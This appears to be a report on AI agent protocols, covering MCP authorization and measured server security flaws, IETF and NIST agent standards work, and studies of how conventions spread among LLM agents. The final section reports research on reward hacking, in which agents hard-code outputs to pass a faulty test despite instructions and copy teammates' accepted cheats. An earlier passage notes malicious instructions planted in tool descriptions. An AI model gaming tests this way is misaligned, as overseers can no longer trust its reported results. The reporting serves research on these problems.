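The July 2026 version dealt mainly with clients that use many servers, and therefore many login services. The maintainers considered such clients more exposed to attacks that pass off one login service as another. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog for July 2026, if a login service's answer names its sender, the client must check that name, and it must not reuse credentials from one login service with another. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject answers that don't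 name the sender, which gives login services time to prepare. They also deprecated automatic registration, but they can't remove it for at least a year.

Authorization itself has stayed optional in every version.

### One authorized connection

Suppose the employee who asked about the travel policy uses a remote file server at files.example, and the company has a login service at login.example. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the connection can go like this:

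1. The client sends a request without a token. The file server refuses it, tells the client where to find its login arrangements, and names the permission the request needs, "files:read".
2. The client looks up those arrangements, learns that login.example issues tokens for this server, and records that name.
3. The client identifies itself to login.example with the address of the file its maker has published. The file lists the addresses to which login.example may send answers.
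4. The client creates a random secret and opens the employee's browser at login.example. Its request includes a fingerprint of the secret, the name of the file server and the permission it wants.
5. The employee logs in and approves. login.example sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and its own name, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
6. The client exchanges the code and the secret for a token. login.example checks that the secret matches the fingerprint, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
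7. The client repeats its original request with the token. The file server checks that the token is valid, was meant for files.example and covers reading files, then runs the search.

The client includes the token in every later request. If the employee asks the agent to edit a file, the server rejects the request and specifies the extra permission required, and the client can ask the employee to approve it.

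The file server never receives the employee's password, and the employee can let an agent read files without letting it change them. But the token proves only that the employee gave this client permission to read. If someone tricks the model into searching for the wrong thing, the token is still valid.

### How many servers are open

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched for MCP servers using two search engines that index machines on the internet. They sent MCP's opening message to 28,715 addresses and found 7,973 live servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the live servers, 40.55 percent let anyone use their tools, 29.00 percent required a fixed token or key, and 30.45 percent used OAuth.

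An open server isn't necessarily a mistake, since one that searches public documentation may have nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers, and most looked like tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers did not report how many servers they examined, so we cannot estimate how common such accidents are.

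Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8 percent, had no OAuth, which sounds much worse. Padilla gathered the addresses in July 2026 from eleven sources, including software registries, MCP directories and internet scans. The two studies' figures differ partly because Padilla's includes servers protected by fixed tokens or keys. Counted the same way, 69.55 percent of Zhou and colleagues' servers had no OAuth.

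Padilla's scanner also left out servers that answered its opening message with an authentication error. Servers that require OAuth normally respond this way to a client without a token, so the method excluded many of the servers that would have lowered the figure. In the one scan that counted servers requiring no credential of any kind, Padilla found 106 such servers among 464, or 23 percent.

More worryingly, Padilla counted 687 tools on the open servers that, judging by their names and descriptions, run commands on the server's computer without requiring a login. Many of the servers seem to have been short-lived experiments, since 193 of the 464 had disappeared three days later. But only 9 of the 41 servers with the most serious problems had disappeared, so the danger is not limited to short-lived experiments.

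The newest data come from *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew 1,000 remote servers at random from MCP's official registry and contacted them on 24 October and 24 November 2026. In November, 275 required credentials and 549 answered an opening message without them. The other 176 were unreachable or gave unclear answers.

The 549 servers may not all have had open tools, because a server can answer an opening message from anyone and require a token only when a client tries to use a tool. In October, 37 servers accepted the older kind of opening message from a client without credentials but refused the newer kind. The November figures suggest that at most two-thirds of the servers that gave a clear answer were open, and the true share may be much lower.

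All these studies cover only servers that outsiders can reach. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an earlier survey of 8,060 servers and 341 clients, which found that local stdio connections were still the most common, so the authorization rules probably do not apply to most MCP servers.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Using OAuth does not guarantee that a server uses it properly. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total:

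- 115 servers had weak checks on automatic registration. In nearly all of these cases, the login service let a stranger register any return address.
- 81 did not insist on the secret from step 6.
- 72 did not show users where their approval would be sent.
- 34 had common OAuth mistakes that have nothing to do with MCP, such as accepting a one-time code twice.

Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers reported the serious ones to the owners, and nine received entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

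The sample was not random. Of 2,428 OAuth servers, the researchers considered only the 1,118 that offered automatic registration, because they could not test the others at scale. They then removed duplicates, broken servers and 316 servers behind strict corporate access controls. These choices excluded companies that were probably more careful and kept only servers with the feature that turned out to have the most flaws.

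Ordinary websites also struggle with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers failed to protect against at least one known threat. Testers in that study could get around the check in step 6 at 43 percent of the providers that supported it. The figure for the MCP servers was 68 percent. MCP's record looks somewhat worse than the web's, but some of the difference may come from how the researchers chose their servers.

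MCP's own rules contributed to the most common flaw. In March 2025 the maintainers recommended automatic registration because it made connecting easier, and they let each server set its own registration policy. Developers then used ready-made OAuth software that accepted almost anything. By the time the maintainers deprecated the feature in July 2026, existing servers already supported it. Nearly half of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found advertised it.

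### Fast rules and slow deployment

MCP had authorization rules within four months of its release. By contrast, the domain name system dates from 1983, and its operators did not cryptographically sign the root zone until 2010. MCP's maintainers could move quickly because OAuth already existed and a small group could decide to adopt it.

Server owners have been slower. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) noted that developers had implemented the June 2025 version more widely than the November 2025 one. In Wang and colleagues' November 2026 sample, 523 servers still accepted the older kind of opening message. Of these, 338 used the November 2025 version, 168 used one of the two earlier 2025 versions, and 17 used the 2024 version, which had no authorization rules. These servers answered without credentials, so they may not represent protected servers, but they show how long old versions remain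 in use.

Only 27 percent of the servers whose version the researchers could see in November supported the July 2026 release. Of the 422 servers that showed only older versions in October and still showed a version in November, 27 now showed the new release, though some of them may have supported it already. Sixteen of the 27 shared a domain, so one operator may have upgraded them all at once.

This is still respectable by the standards of older protocols. About a year after the first rules appeared, nearly 60 percent of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found required some kind of credential, while DMARC was still rare among popular domains several years after its release. But the comparison overstates what MCP achieved, because a business that puts private data online has an immediate reason to protect it and could have used a fixed key without MCP.

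### Why many servers remain unprotected

Authorization is optional for MCP servers. Those that support it and connect over the web "should" follow the specification's OAuth rules, a word that allows exceptions. Several researchers nevertheless describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers, and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) dates this requirement to June 2025.

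Zhou and colleagues want the maintainers to turn more recommendations into requirements. This might help a little, but their results suggest it would not be enough. The March 2025 rules already required every client to use the secret from step 6 and login services to implement OAuth 2.1, a version of OAuth in which checking that secret is standard. Two-thirds of the servers they tested still let clients skip it.

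Copied code probably matters more than the wording of the rules. Padilla blames MCP's development tools, because the standard command for creating a new server produces one without a login. Elasticsearch and Redis, two popular data storage systems, had a similar problem when their default settings left them open to the network. A developer who follows a tutorial and puts the resulting server on a public hosting service may leave it open without ever deciding to.

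Shared code can spread mistakes even to large companies. *MCPGuard* (2026) reports that all 32 public servers it tested, from providers including Adobe, Google and Microsoft, accepted two kinds of malformed data that MCP's TypeScript SDK failed to reject. These flaws were unrelated to authorization, but they suggest that a safe default in the official SDKs would reach many more servers than a new sentence in the specification.

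### Who can turn away an insecure server

Hosting companies come closest to an enforcement point. Sohail examined 76 reachable servers, 56 of them on Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers. Smithery checks OAuth tokens at a gateway in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to write that code themselves. On Smithery, 53 servers demanded authorization, and none was open. Among the 20 hosted elsewhere, 10 demanded authorization and 7 were open. (The other six servers failed to connect properly.)

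The sample is small, and Sohail acknowledges that security-conscious developers may be more likely to choose Smithery. But a gateway explains the pattern well, because one company's decision covers every server behind it. According to Padilla, general hosting services that many developers use, such as Vercel and Railway, don't require a login.

Authorization at the gateway also makes servers harder to inspect. Security researchers look for malicious instructions in the descriptions of a server's tools, and they can't read those descriptions without logging in. Sohail could not inspect 63 of the 76 servers for this reason. Requiring a login keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop a server's operator from putting malicious instructions in the descriptions.

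Large AI applications and the official registry show little sign of turning away servers without authorization. In October, more than 60 percent of the registry entries that Wang and colleagues sampled answered requests without credentials. Padilla recommended that registries show users whether each server requires a login, a much weaker measure than refusing to list servers that don't. MCP does require clients to refuse some connections. Since November 2025, for example, a client must stop if the login service does not advertise support for the check in step 6. But these rules affect only servers that already use OAuth, so an owner can avoid them all by not requiring a login.

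Client makers have less reason to act than browser makers did. Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites protect the person using Chrome. But if a company leaves its customer database open, the victims are the company and its customers, and the user of the AI application that connects to it may notice nothing wrong. A client that refused every open server would also lose harmless ones, such as public documentation search, and it usually can't tell which open servers their owners meant to protect.

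If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused to connect to servers without a login, that could push owners to add one, since few would want to lose all three. Gmail's rules give bulk senders a similar reason to authenticate their mail. The refusal itself would not protect data on a server that stayed open, because a thief could connect with other software.

### Would a stricter first version have spread?

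The best defense of MCP's designers is that security features don't protect anyone if developers don't adopt the protocol. If the first version had required OAuth everywhere, a developer would have needed a login service just to let Claude read a file on the same computer. MCP spread partly because developers could try it in an afternoon. The card payment standard SET had much stronger security than its rival and failed largely because it was hard to install. The evidence supports leaving authorization out for local servers, which would have gained almost nothing from it.

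The defense is weaker for remote servers. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced support in the same month as the first OAuth rules or later, so those rules did not deter the most important adopters. Large companies may even have welcomed them, because they could hardly connect agents to customers' accounts without some authorization. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly SDK downloads had quadrupled that year, while the maintainers were still tightening the rules. But any server owner could ignore the rules, so this growth is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had been compulsory.

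Padilla proposes a middle course between requiring OAuth everywhere and leaving it optional. The SDKs would turn on OAuth by default for any server reachable over the network. The owner of an open server, such as one for public documentation, would need to change one setting to turn OAuth off, and local servers would work as before. Smithery's gateway suggests that the extra work for other developers could be small if a hosting company handled the logins.

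The maintainers could have done this most easily in March 2025, when they introduced OAuth and replaced the protocol's first remote transport. Developers had to change their remote servers then anyway, and far fewer servers existed. Changing the default now would make some servers reject their existing clients once the owners updated the SDK. The maintainers accepted a similar disruption in July 2026 to make busy servers easier to run.

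## IETF and NIST: formal standards bodies enter in 2026

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth, which the IETF standardized long before AI agents used it. In 2026 the IETF and NIST began working directly on agents. By then MCP was the usual way to connect models to tools, so both had to find a useful role alongside protocols they had not written and could not change.

### A layer beneath MCP and A2A

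At the IETF's Montreal meeting in November 2025, the engineer Jonathan Rosenberg and a colleague held an informal discussion of agent communication. About 125 people attended in person and roughly as many online. The colleague argued in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) that standards from a body like the IETF usually spread much further than a single vendor's. MCP is a counterexample, since one company designed it and that company's main rivals adopted it within six months.

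In January, Raggett (2026) told a W3C mailing list that the organizers' plan included a new agent protocol, starting from A2A. By June they had dropped that part. The formal request, Krishnan's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), proposed a protocol for long-lived sessions and a framework showing how it would fit with existing standards.

The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) places the session protocol below MCP or A2A and above the protocols that move data across the internet. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a business trip to three cities. The agent passes the flights to one agent, the hotels to another and some documents to a translation service. While they work, the user says aloud that two cities will be enough. The agent has to cancel the third city's flight, hotel and translation, change the other bookings, and find out whether it has already paid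 for anything.

Ordinary web requests are independent of one another, so the agent needs its own record of which request belongs to which part of the trip. The other agents may handle cancellations in different ways. A session protocol would link related requests and provide standard ways to change, pause or cancel parts of the work. It would carry speech, text and files at the same time, and an urgent cancellation could overtake a large file transfer. MCP, A2A and other protocols could use it instead of each developing its own version.

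OSI had a session layer too, the fifth of its seven, and the internet managed without one.

The proposed group's draft charter excluded agents' behavior and decision-making. The group could design a standard way for an agent to ask its user to confirm an action, but it would not try to stop models from hallucinating. Altanai Bisht, who attended the session, objected that the protocol should at least help applications detect misuse such as fake calls.

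### The show of hands in Vienna

The proponents presented this plan on 23 July 2026 at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, in a session meant to establish whether to form a working group. The IETF recorded 368 attendees. The results below come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that one of the chairs used an AI agent to compile from notes and the chat log.

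| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
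| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most people wanted a group but rejected its proposed scope. Laurent Ciavaglia, a proponent from Nokia, cautioned that a scope can be incomplete without being wrong. But many of the 124 votes against the scope were probably objections that it was too broad, since several speakers wanted the group to do less.

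The last two rows are more worrying, because more than three times as many people offered to work on documents as offered to implement them. The chairs added the implementation question during the session, only 110 people answered it, and an engineer at a meeting often cannot commit an employer's products. Even so, a standard for agents needs the companies that make AI applications and agent protocols, and 42 volunteers of unknown affiliation do not show that those companies are interested.

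### Why would MCP and A2A move?

The proponents warned of fragmentation, because MCP, A2A and other projects handle sessions differently. Suhas Nandakumar, an engineer who builds such systems, described dozens of agent frameworks with their own transports and a growing amount of custom code to connect them. Grace Rachmany replied that this could be early experimentation. Her argument is reasonable for long-running work among several agents, since few companies have much experience with it. TCP/IP's developers tried several prototypes before settling on a design, and agent developers may need the same freedom.

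Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild on an IETF layer when their protocols already handled sessions and context at scale. The question was harder to answer because MCP was about to remove sessions, which Maxwell Gerber pointed out in the chat. The MCP version that removed them is dated five days after the meeting.

Rosenberg thought MCP's trouble with sessions proved the need for a better design, one that let a busy service run many copies of a server without tying each client to one copy. Such a design may be possible, but MCP's maintainers had already settled on a simpler solution. An MCP charter assigns session mechanics to the project's Transports group, so any move to the IETF's design would need that group's agreement. A member of the MCP project had proposed changes to the IETF's draft charter, a sign of some goodwill.

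Ted Hardie, a veteran IETF participant, thought the agents needed a way to pass context to one another across companies and devices. He suggested describing the work in those terms to reassure MCP and A2A developers that nobody wanted to replace their protocols. Parisa Foroughi noted that A2A already has a context identifier for agents working toward the same objective. Brian Trammell answered that the IETF could define what such an identifier means, and that A2A and other protocols could then adopt the definition.

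Trammell's version would achieve less than a new session layer, but it would also require much less change to existing projects. A developer could add a shared identifier without replacing the underlying transport. Mark Nottingham and Richard Barnes doubted that the problem belonged in a protocol at all. Barnes observed that the protocols for web pages, email and domain names have no way to pause and resume work.

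### Whether to wait for working code

Stephen Farrell wanted the group to wait for others to produce a proof of concept before deciding which gaps to fill. He was most concerned about authorization. In the trip example, the hotel agent may call a payment agent, which may call a bank, and each needs information about what the user approved. Farrell doubted that anyone had shown how to pass that information along safely. Brian Carpenter, the former OSI advocate, agreed that crossing from one organization to another made everything harder.

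Cullen Jennings, a proponent from Cisco, accepted that some of these uses might be impossible to secure with today's methods, but he concluded that the work belonged at the IETF because of its rigor about security and privacy. Others feared that the IETF would fall behind outside projects if it delayed.

The history of OSI and TCP/IP supports Farrell's view on the order of work, but waiting is also risky because a flawed design can spread in the meantime, as MCP's automatic client registration did. A sensible compromise would be for the group to test one difficult case first, such as the chain from hotel to bank, and postpone the broad framework. Under the draft charter, the group would work on both in parallel.

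### Was the group chartered?

The IETF vote did not charter the group, although *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". A show of hands at the IETF is advisory. Participants confirm consensus on a mailing list, and a steering group has to approve the charter. The article also explains that the charter needed rewriting before the steering group could review it.

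After the session, the IETF's responsible area director confirmed that the group would get a new mailing list, where the chairs planned to revise the group's scope. At the IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, the agenda for a session on auditing listed agentproto as related work, next to established groups such as OAuth. That suggests the effort was still active but does not establish that it had a charter.

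### Finding another agent

A proposal on agent discovery moved faster. A2A's Agent Cards describe an agent to anyone who already knows where to look, but a restaurant's agent first has to find the supplier's agent. Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN), the group for this problem, held its own session two days before the agentproto vote. According to IETF minutes, the area director had laid out a timetable for having the group ready by November. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) described the outcome as a deferral, but the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) shows an approved charter and an active group as of 22 October.

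The steering group had pushed for a clearer document. On 31 August one of its members, Roman Danyliw, blocked the draft, according to the IETF ballot. Among other things, the draft told the working group to "consider" protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the information exchanged. Danyliw asked whether that meant the group could ignore these protections. MCP's authorization rules have the same weakness because they are optional.

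DAWN's scope was narrow even before the block. The IETF's August draft excluded a search index for the whole internet, permanent identifiers for agents, agent registration, and methods for judging whether to trust an agent. It scheduled the finished protocol for December 2027. Two new versions of MCP are planned before then.

Others are already proposing ways to list agents in the DNS. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals. Under Verisign's, the supplier at plums.example could publish one record listing the names of its agents and a separate record for each agent. Each agent's record would give the protocol it supports, what it can do, where to reach it and data for checking its key. The restaurant's agent would look up these records much as a browser looks up an address.

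Identity Digital, which runs registries with more than 34 million domains, proposes giving each agent an identity that is backed by an accountable organization and would survive a change of keys or of the domain's owner. In July, Vint Cerf joined the advisory board of the division behind the proposal. Another project, Groundmark, needs no central registry, because agents sign their requests and publish their keys in the DNS. But it depends on DNSSEC, which most operators would have to set up first.

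The companies behind these proposals have a clear commercial interest. The full title of CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* says that the domain industry "Would Like to Sell It". This interest isn't a reason to reject the proposals, since the DNS already works everywhere and an agent's owner could use a domain it already has. But a registry makes money from each new name whether or not the name makes an agent trustworthy, so it has little reason to support a design that works without domains.

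On 10 November, less than three weeks after DAWN's approval, the Linux Foundation took in the Agent Name Service, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). The service is another DNS-based system for finding and verifying agents, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, works on it. If agents start using it in 2027, the IETF may again standardize what developers have already deployed.

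### Giving an agent its own identity

Much of the IETF's other work on agents concerns distinguishing an agent from its user. Suppose an employee who can read and delete the company's files asks an agent to tidy a folder. If the agent uses the employee's login, it can delete everything the employee can, and the log will show that the employee did it. If the agent has its own identity, the company can let it read files but not delete them, tell its actions apart from the employee's, and cut off its access without locking the employee out. The agentproto charter gave these reasons for separate identities but left the design to other groups.

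One of those groups, WIMSE, works on identity for software that runs across several systems. In late August Charles Eckel, the area director responsible for agentproto, noted that WIMSE was adopting AIMS, a draft on agent identity and authorization. The draft relies on OAuth for delegation, the step in which a user passes some authority to an agent, so it extends systems that companies already run.

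Dick Hardt's AAuth departs further from current practice. Its "mission" provides context for many interactions that pursue one goal. In the trip example, the flight and hotel bookings would belong to the same mission, and a payment agent could see what the purchase was for. Hardie warned against letting a token that identifies a request as part of the trip also serve as permission to spend money, because a thief or a confused agent could then use it to make payments.

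An unrelated draft is also called AAuth, so a company that asks its supplier to support "AAuth" has to specify which one. Such confusion is normal at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the number of drafts is weak evidence of what people will use.

All these designs still have to connect an agent to someone who can answer for it. At the agentproto session, Naveed Ihsanullah, who wrote Identity Digital's proposal, pointed out that credentials expire and sessions end, but a dispute may come up months later. A log entry showing that agent 4471 deleted the files is of little use if nobody recorded who ran it. The problem is real, though Ihsanullah's employer would profit from a solution built on domain names.

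### NIST's initiative

On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a program on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain
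- research on the security and identity of agents

NIST's approach is almost the reverse of GOSIP. The agency now wants industry to write the standards, and plans to contribute research, guidelines and public consultation. This approach protects NIST from backing another OSI. But companies that write their own standards have less reason to include rules that cost them money and mainly protect outsiders, and the initiative includes no way to require them.

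In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft published twelve days before the initiative, NIST asked whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task, what counts as strong authentication, and how to issue, replace and revoke an agent's keys. An identity that lasts for one task is less useful to a thief, but it makes Ihsanullah's problem worse unless someone keeps a record linking that identity to an owner. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST wanted to be able to trace actions to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, using existing standards such as OAuth.

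NIST later drew on the comments it received to describe weak practices in current agent systems, many of which it called "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". It recommended that companies start with the identity standards they already have. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Harold Booth and three co-authors, set out principles for managing agents' identities. Both are blog posts, which can help willing companies but put no pressure on the others.

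NIST's aim of US leadership also faces competition from companies based elsewhere. Five of the nine people who requested the agentproto session listed addresses at Huawei, Alibaba or China Mobile, and a sixth listed one at Nokia. Hayes found that people from Huawei, China Mobile, Nokia and Deutsche Telekom had helped write DAWN's drafts. IETF participants formally speak for themselves, but telecommunications companies clearly want a say in how agents communicate.

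### What a formal body can still do

The IETF's most promising role is to supply components that agent protocols can adopt while keeping the rest of their design. MCP uses OAuth, and Visa built its protocol for shopping agents on the same signature method as the IETF's draft for identifying bots. AIMS and a shared context identifier would also fit this role, but a full session layer would not. The projects above it would have to give up work they have already done, and most of the benefit would come only when agents on both sides supported it.

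Formal bodies can also standardize conventions that are already dominant, and doing so can settle important details. The IETF's robots.txt standard, for example, specifies what a crawler should do when a site's server is failing, which crawler operators might otherwise decide in their own favor. MCP is a poor candidate for this for now because it is still changing quickly.

Certification would suit NIST better than protocol design, since measurement is its specialty. MCP has its own conformance tests, but an independent laboratory could give a bank or a hospital more confidence in a supplier's results. The laboratory could check whether a server rejects expired tokens, or whether a company can shut off one agent without affecting others. No laboratory could check what an agent believes, so the old problem with FIPA's language would remain.

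A purchasing rule would have the most force, and NIST's guidance could provide the text. The US order on email authentication had ready technology and easy compliance checks, which GOSIP lacked. Agencies could start with a rule that is just as easy to check, such as refusing to buy agents that act only under an employee's login. NIST has not proposed such a rule, and the rule would first need an agreed way for agents to identify themselves.

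## Conventions that AI agents form among themselves

The IETF and NIST are writing rules for agents, but agents can also pick up habits from one another. What a language model does next depends on both its instructions and the messages it receives from other agents. A habit that spreads this way could work like a standard that nobody wrote, or it could lead agents to break a rule in their instructions.

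### The naming game

Researchers often use the naming game to study how conventions form. In this game, pairs of players try to say the same name without discussing it. Suppose four agents can each say Q or M. Paired agents gain 100 points each if they match and lose 50 each if they don't.

1. Agent 1 says Q and agent 2 says M, so both lose points. Agents 3 and 4 both say M and gain points.
2. The agents change partners. Agent 1 has switched to its last partner's name, M, and matches agent 3. Agent 2 has switched to Q and fails to match agent 4.
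3. Agent 2 goes back to M. If agent 4 stays with M, which has worked for it before, all four now use the same name.

Neither name was better than the other, and no agent was trying to make the whole group agree.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 agents that all used the same model. Each agent chose from ten letters and could see its last five interactions. Its instructions described a game between two players and did not mention a group. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, groups settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, where a round has as many pairings as there are agents. Groups using the older Llama 2 took longer. A group of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds to the smaller Llama 3 groups.

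### A bias that single agents do not show

Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers limited the choice to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 5,079 times out of 10,000, a difference from half that could be due to chance. But groups of these agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85 percent of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Differences like this make M slightly more common, so agents meet more partners who say M, and M's lead grows.

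The result was less clear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that outcomes become more predictable as groups of agents grow. They also had agents choose between "her" and "his". Single agents from four models had nearly the same leanings, but groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his", so a company that tests its agents one at a time would miss the difference.

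### How many holdouts it takes

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always said the other letter. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
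| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Laboratory experiments with people found that a committed minority needs to reach about 25 percent of a group to replace a convention. For AI agents, the critical mass depends on the model and on which convention the minority is trying to replace. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the convention Q without any committed agents. The Llama 3 figures rest on only three runs, but the differences between models are large.

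### Do the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game, and most identified repeating a successful move as the best strategy.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that it appeared to each agent that it had a single partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful choice, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would not have agreed. Agents that were reproducing a known outcome would also not have adopted a minority's choice.

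This is a good answer to the objection that the models were reciting a result, but a later replication supports a weaker version of that objection. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models that anyone can download, and groups of agents using 10 of them formed a convention. With five of the models, agents matched in all of the first 20 pairings, always on the first name in the list. When each agent got the list in a different order, groups using these five models took somewhat longer but still settled on the same name. Their agents had largely agreed before the game began because they shared a preference for that name.

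*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a shared habit as a norm only if members' reactions to one another keep it going and similar groups could have settled on a different one. Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same water hole, but that doesn't make drinking there a norm. If agents share a habit only because they run on the same model, a few dissenters may have little effect, and it may be easier to change the model or its instructions.

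Bin Tareaf also tested whether a committed minority could change a group's convention. With two of the models, groups switched when the minority reached 20 percent. Five models needed a minority of 30 or 40 percent, and two others did not switch even at 40 percent. Small changes to the setup could matter just as much. Groups using Microsoft's Phi-3 formed conventions when a sentence described each agent's character, but not when a table did. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results may not hold for the strongest models.

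### Which agents have the most influence

Real-world groups of agents will often mix models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model in one group, and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label. They tested seven model families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, and in every one the strongest model's label won most often. When they mixed only two Claude models, the stronger one's label won 81 percent of the time, and with two GPT-5 models it won 67 percent. When they mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39, 36 and 25 percent of the time, so a clear winner seems to require a gap in capability. The researchers think stronger models more consistently repeat whatever is most common in their memory, so other agents' labels affect them less.

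The size of the committed minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on its members' positions in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents using the recorded choice patterns of four older models. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had many connections and most had few, the median minority needed was 3 percent if its members held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if they were placed at random, and 35 percent if they held the least-connected positions.

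A few rule-following agents could set a norm if they never gave way and dealt with many others, as a large marketplace's agent would. An attacker in the same position could undo it. But in the naming game, the names Q and M work equally well, so an agent loses nothing by switching once its partners have switched. Following a safety rule usually has some downside for the agent, so the result may not carry over to safety rules.

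### When breaking the rule pays

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a rule that agents could not follow without failing a test. In 17 experiments, whose designs Vaid fixed in advance, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems that each contained one faulty test. For example, if the task is to add two numbers, the faulty test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, but an agent can cheat by writing a program that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. The instructions prohibited such cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

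In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automated check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

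Ninety-four percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat in the record also raised cheating in other models, from 9 to 86 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's training methods explain the difference.

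Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

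Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new work mainly within a single conversation. There, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. This suggests that the habit depended mostly on what was still in the model's context.

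### Whether honest agents can hold the line

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. The record did not label any work as accepted. Cheating rose from 11 percent of agents in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

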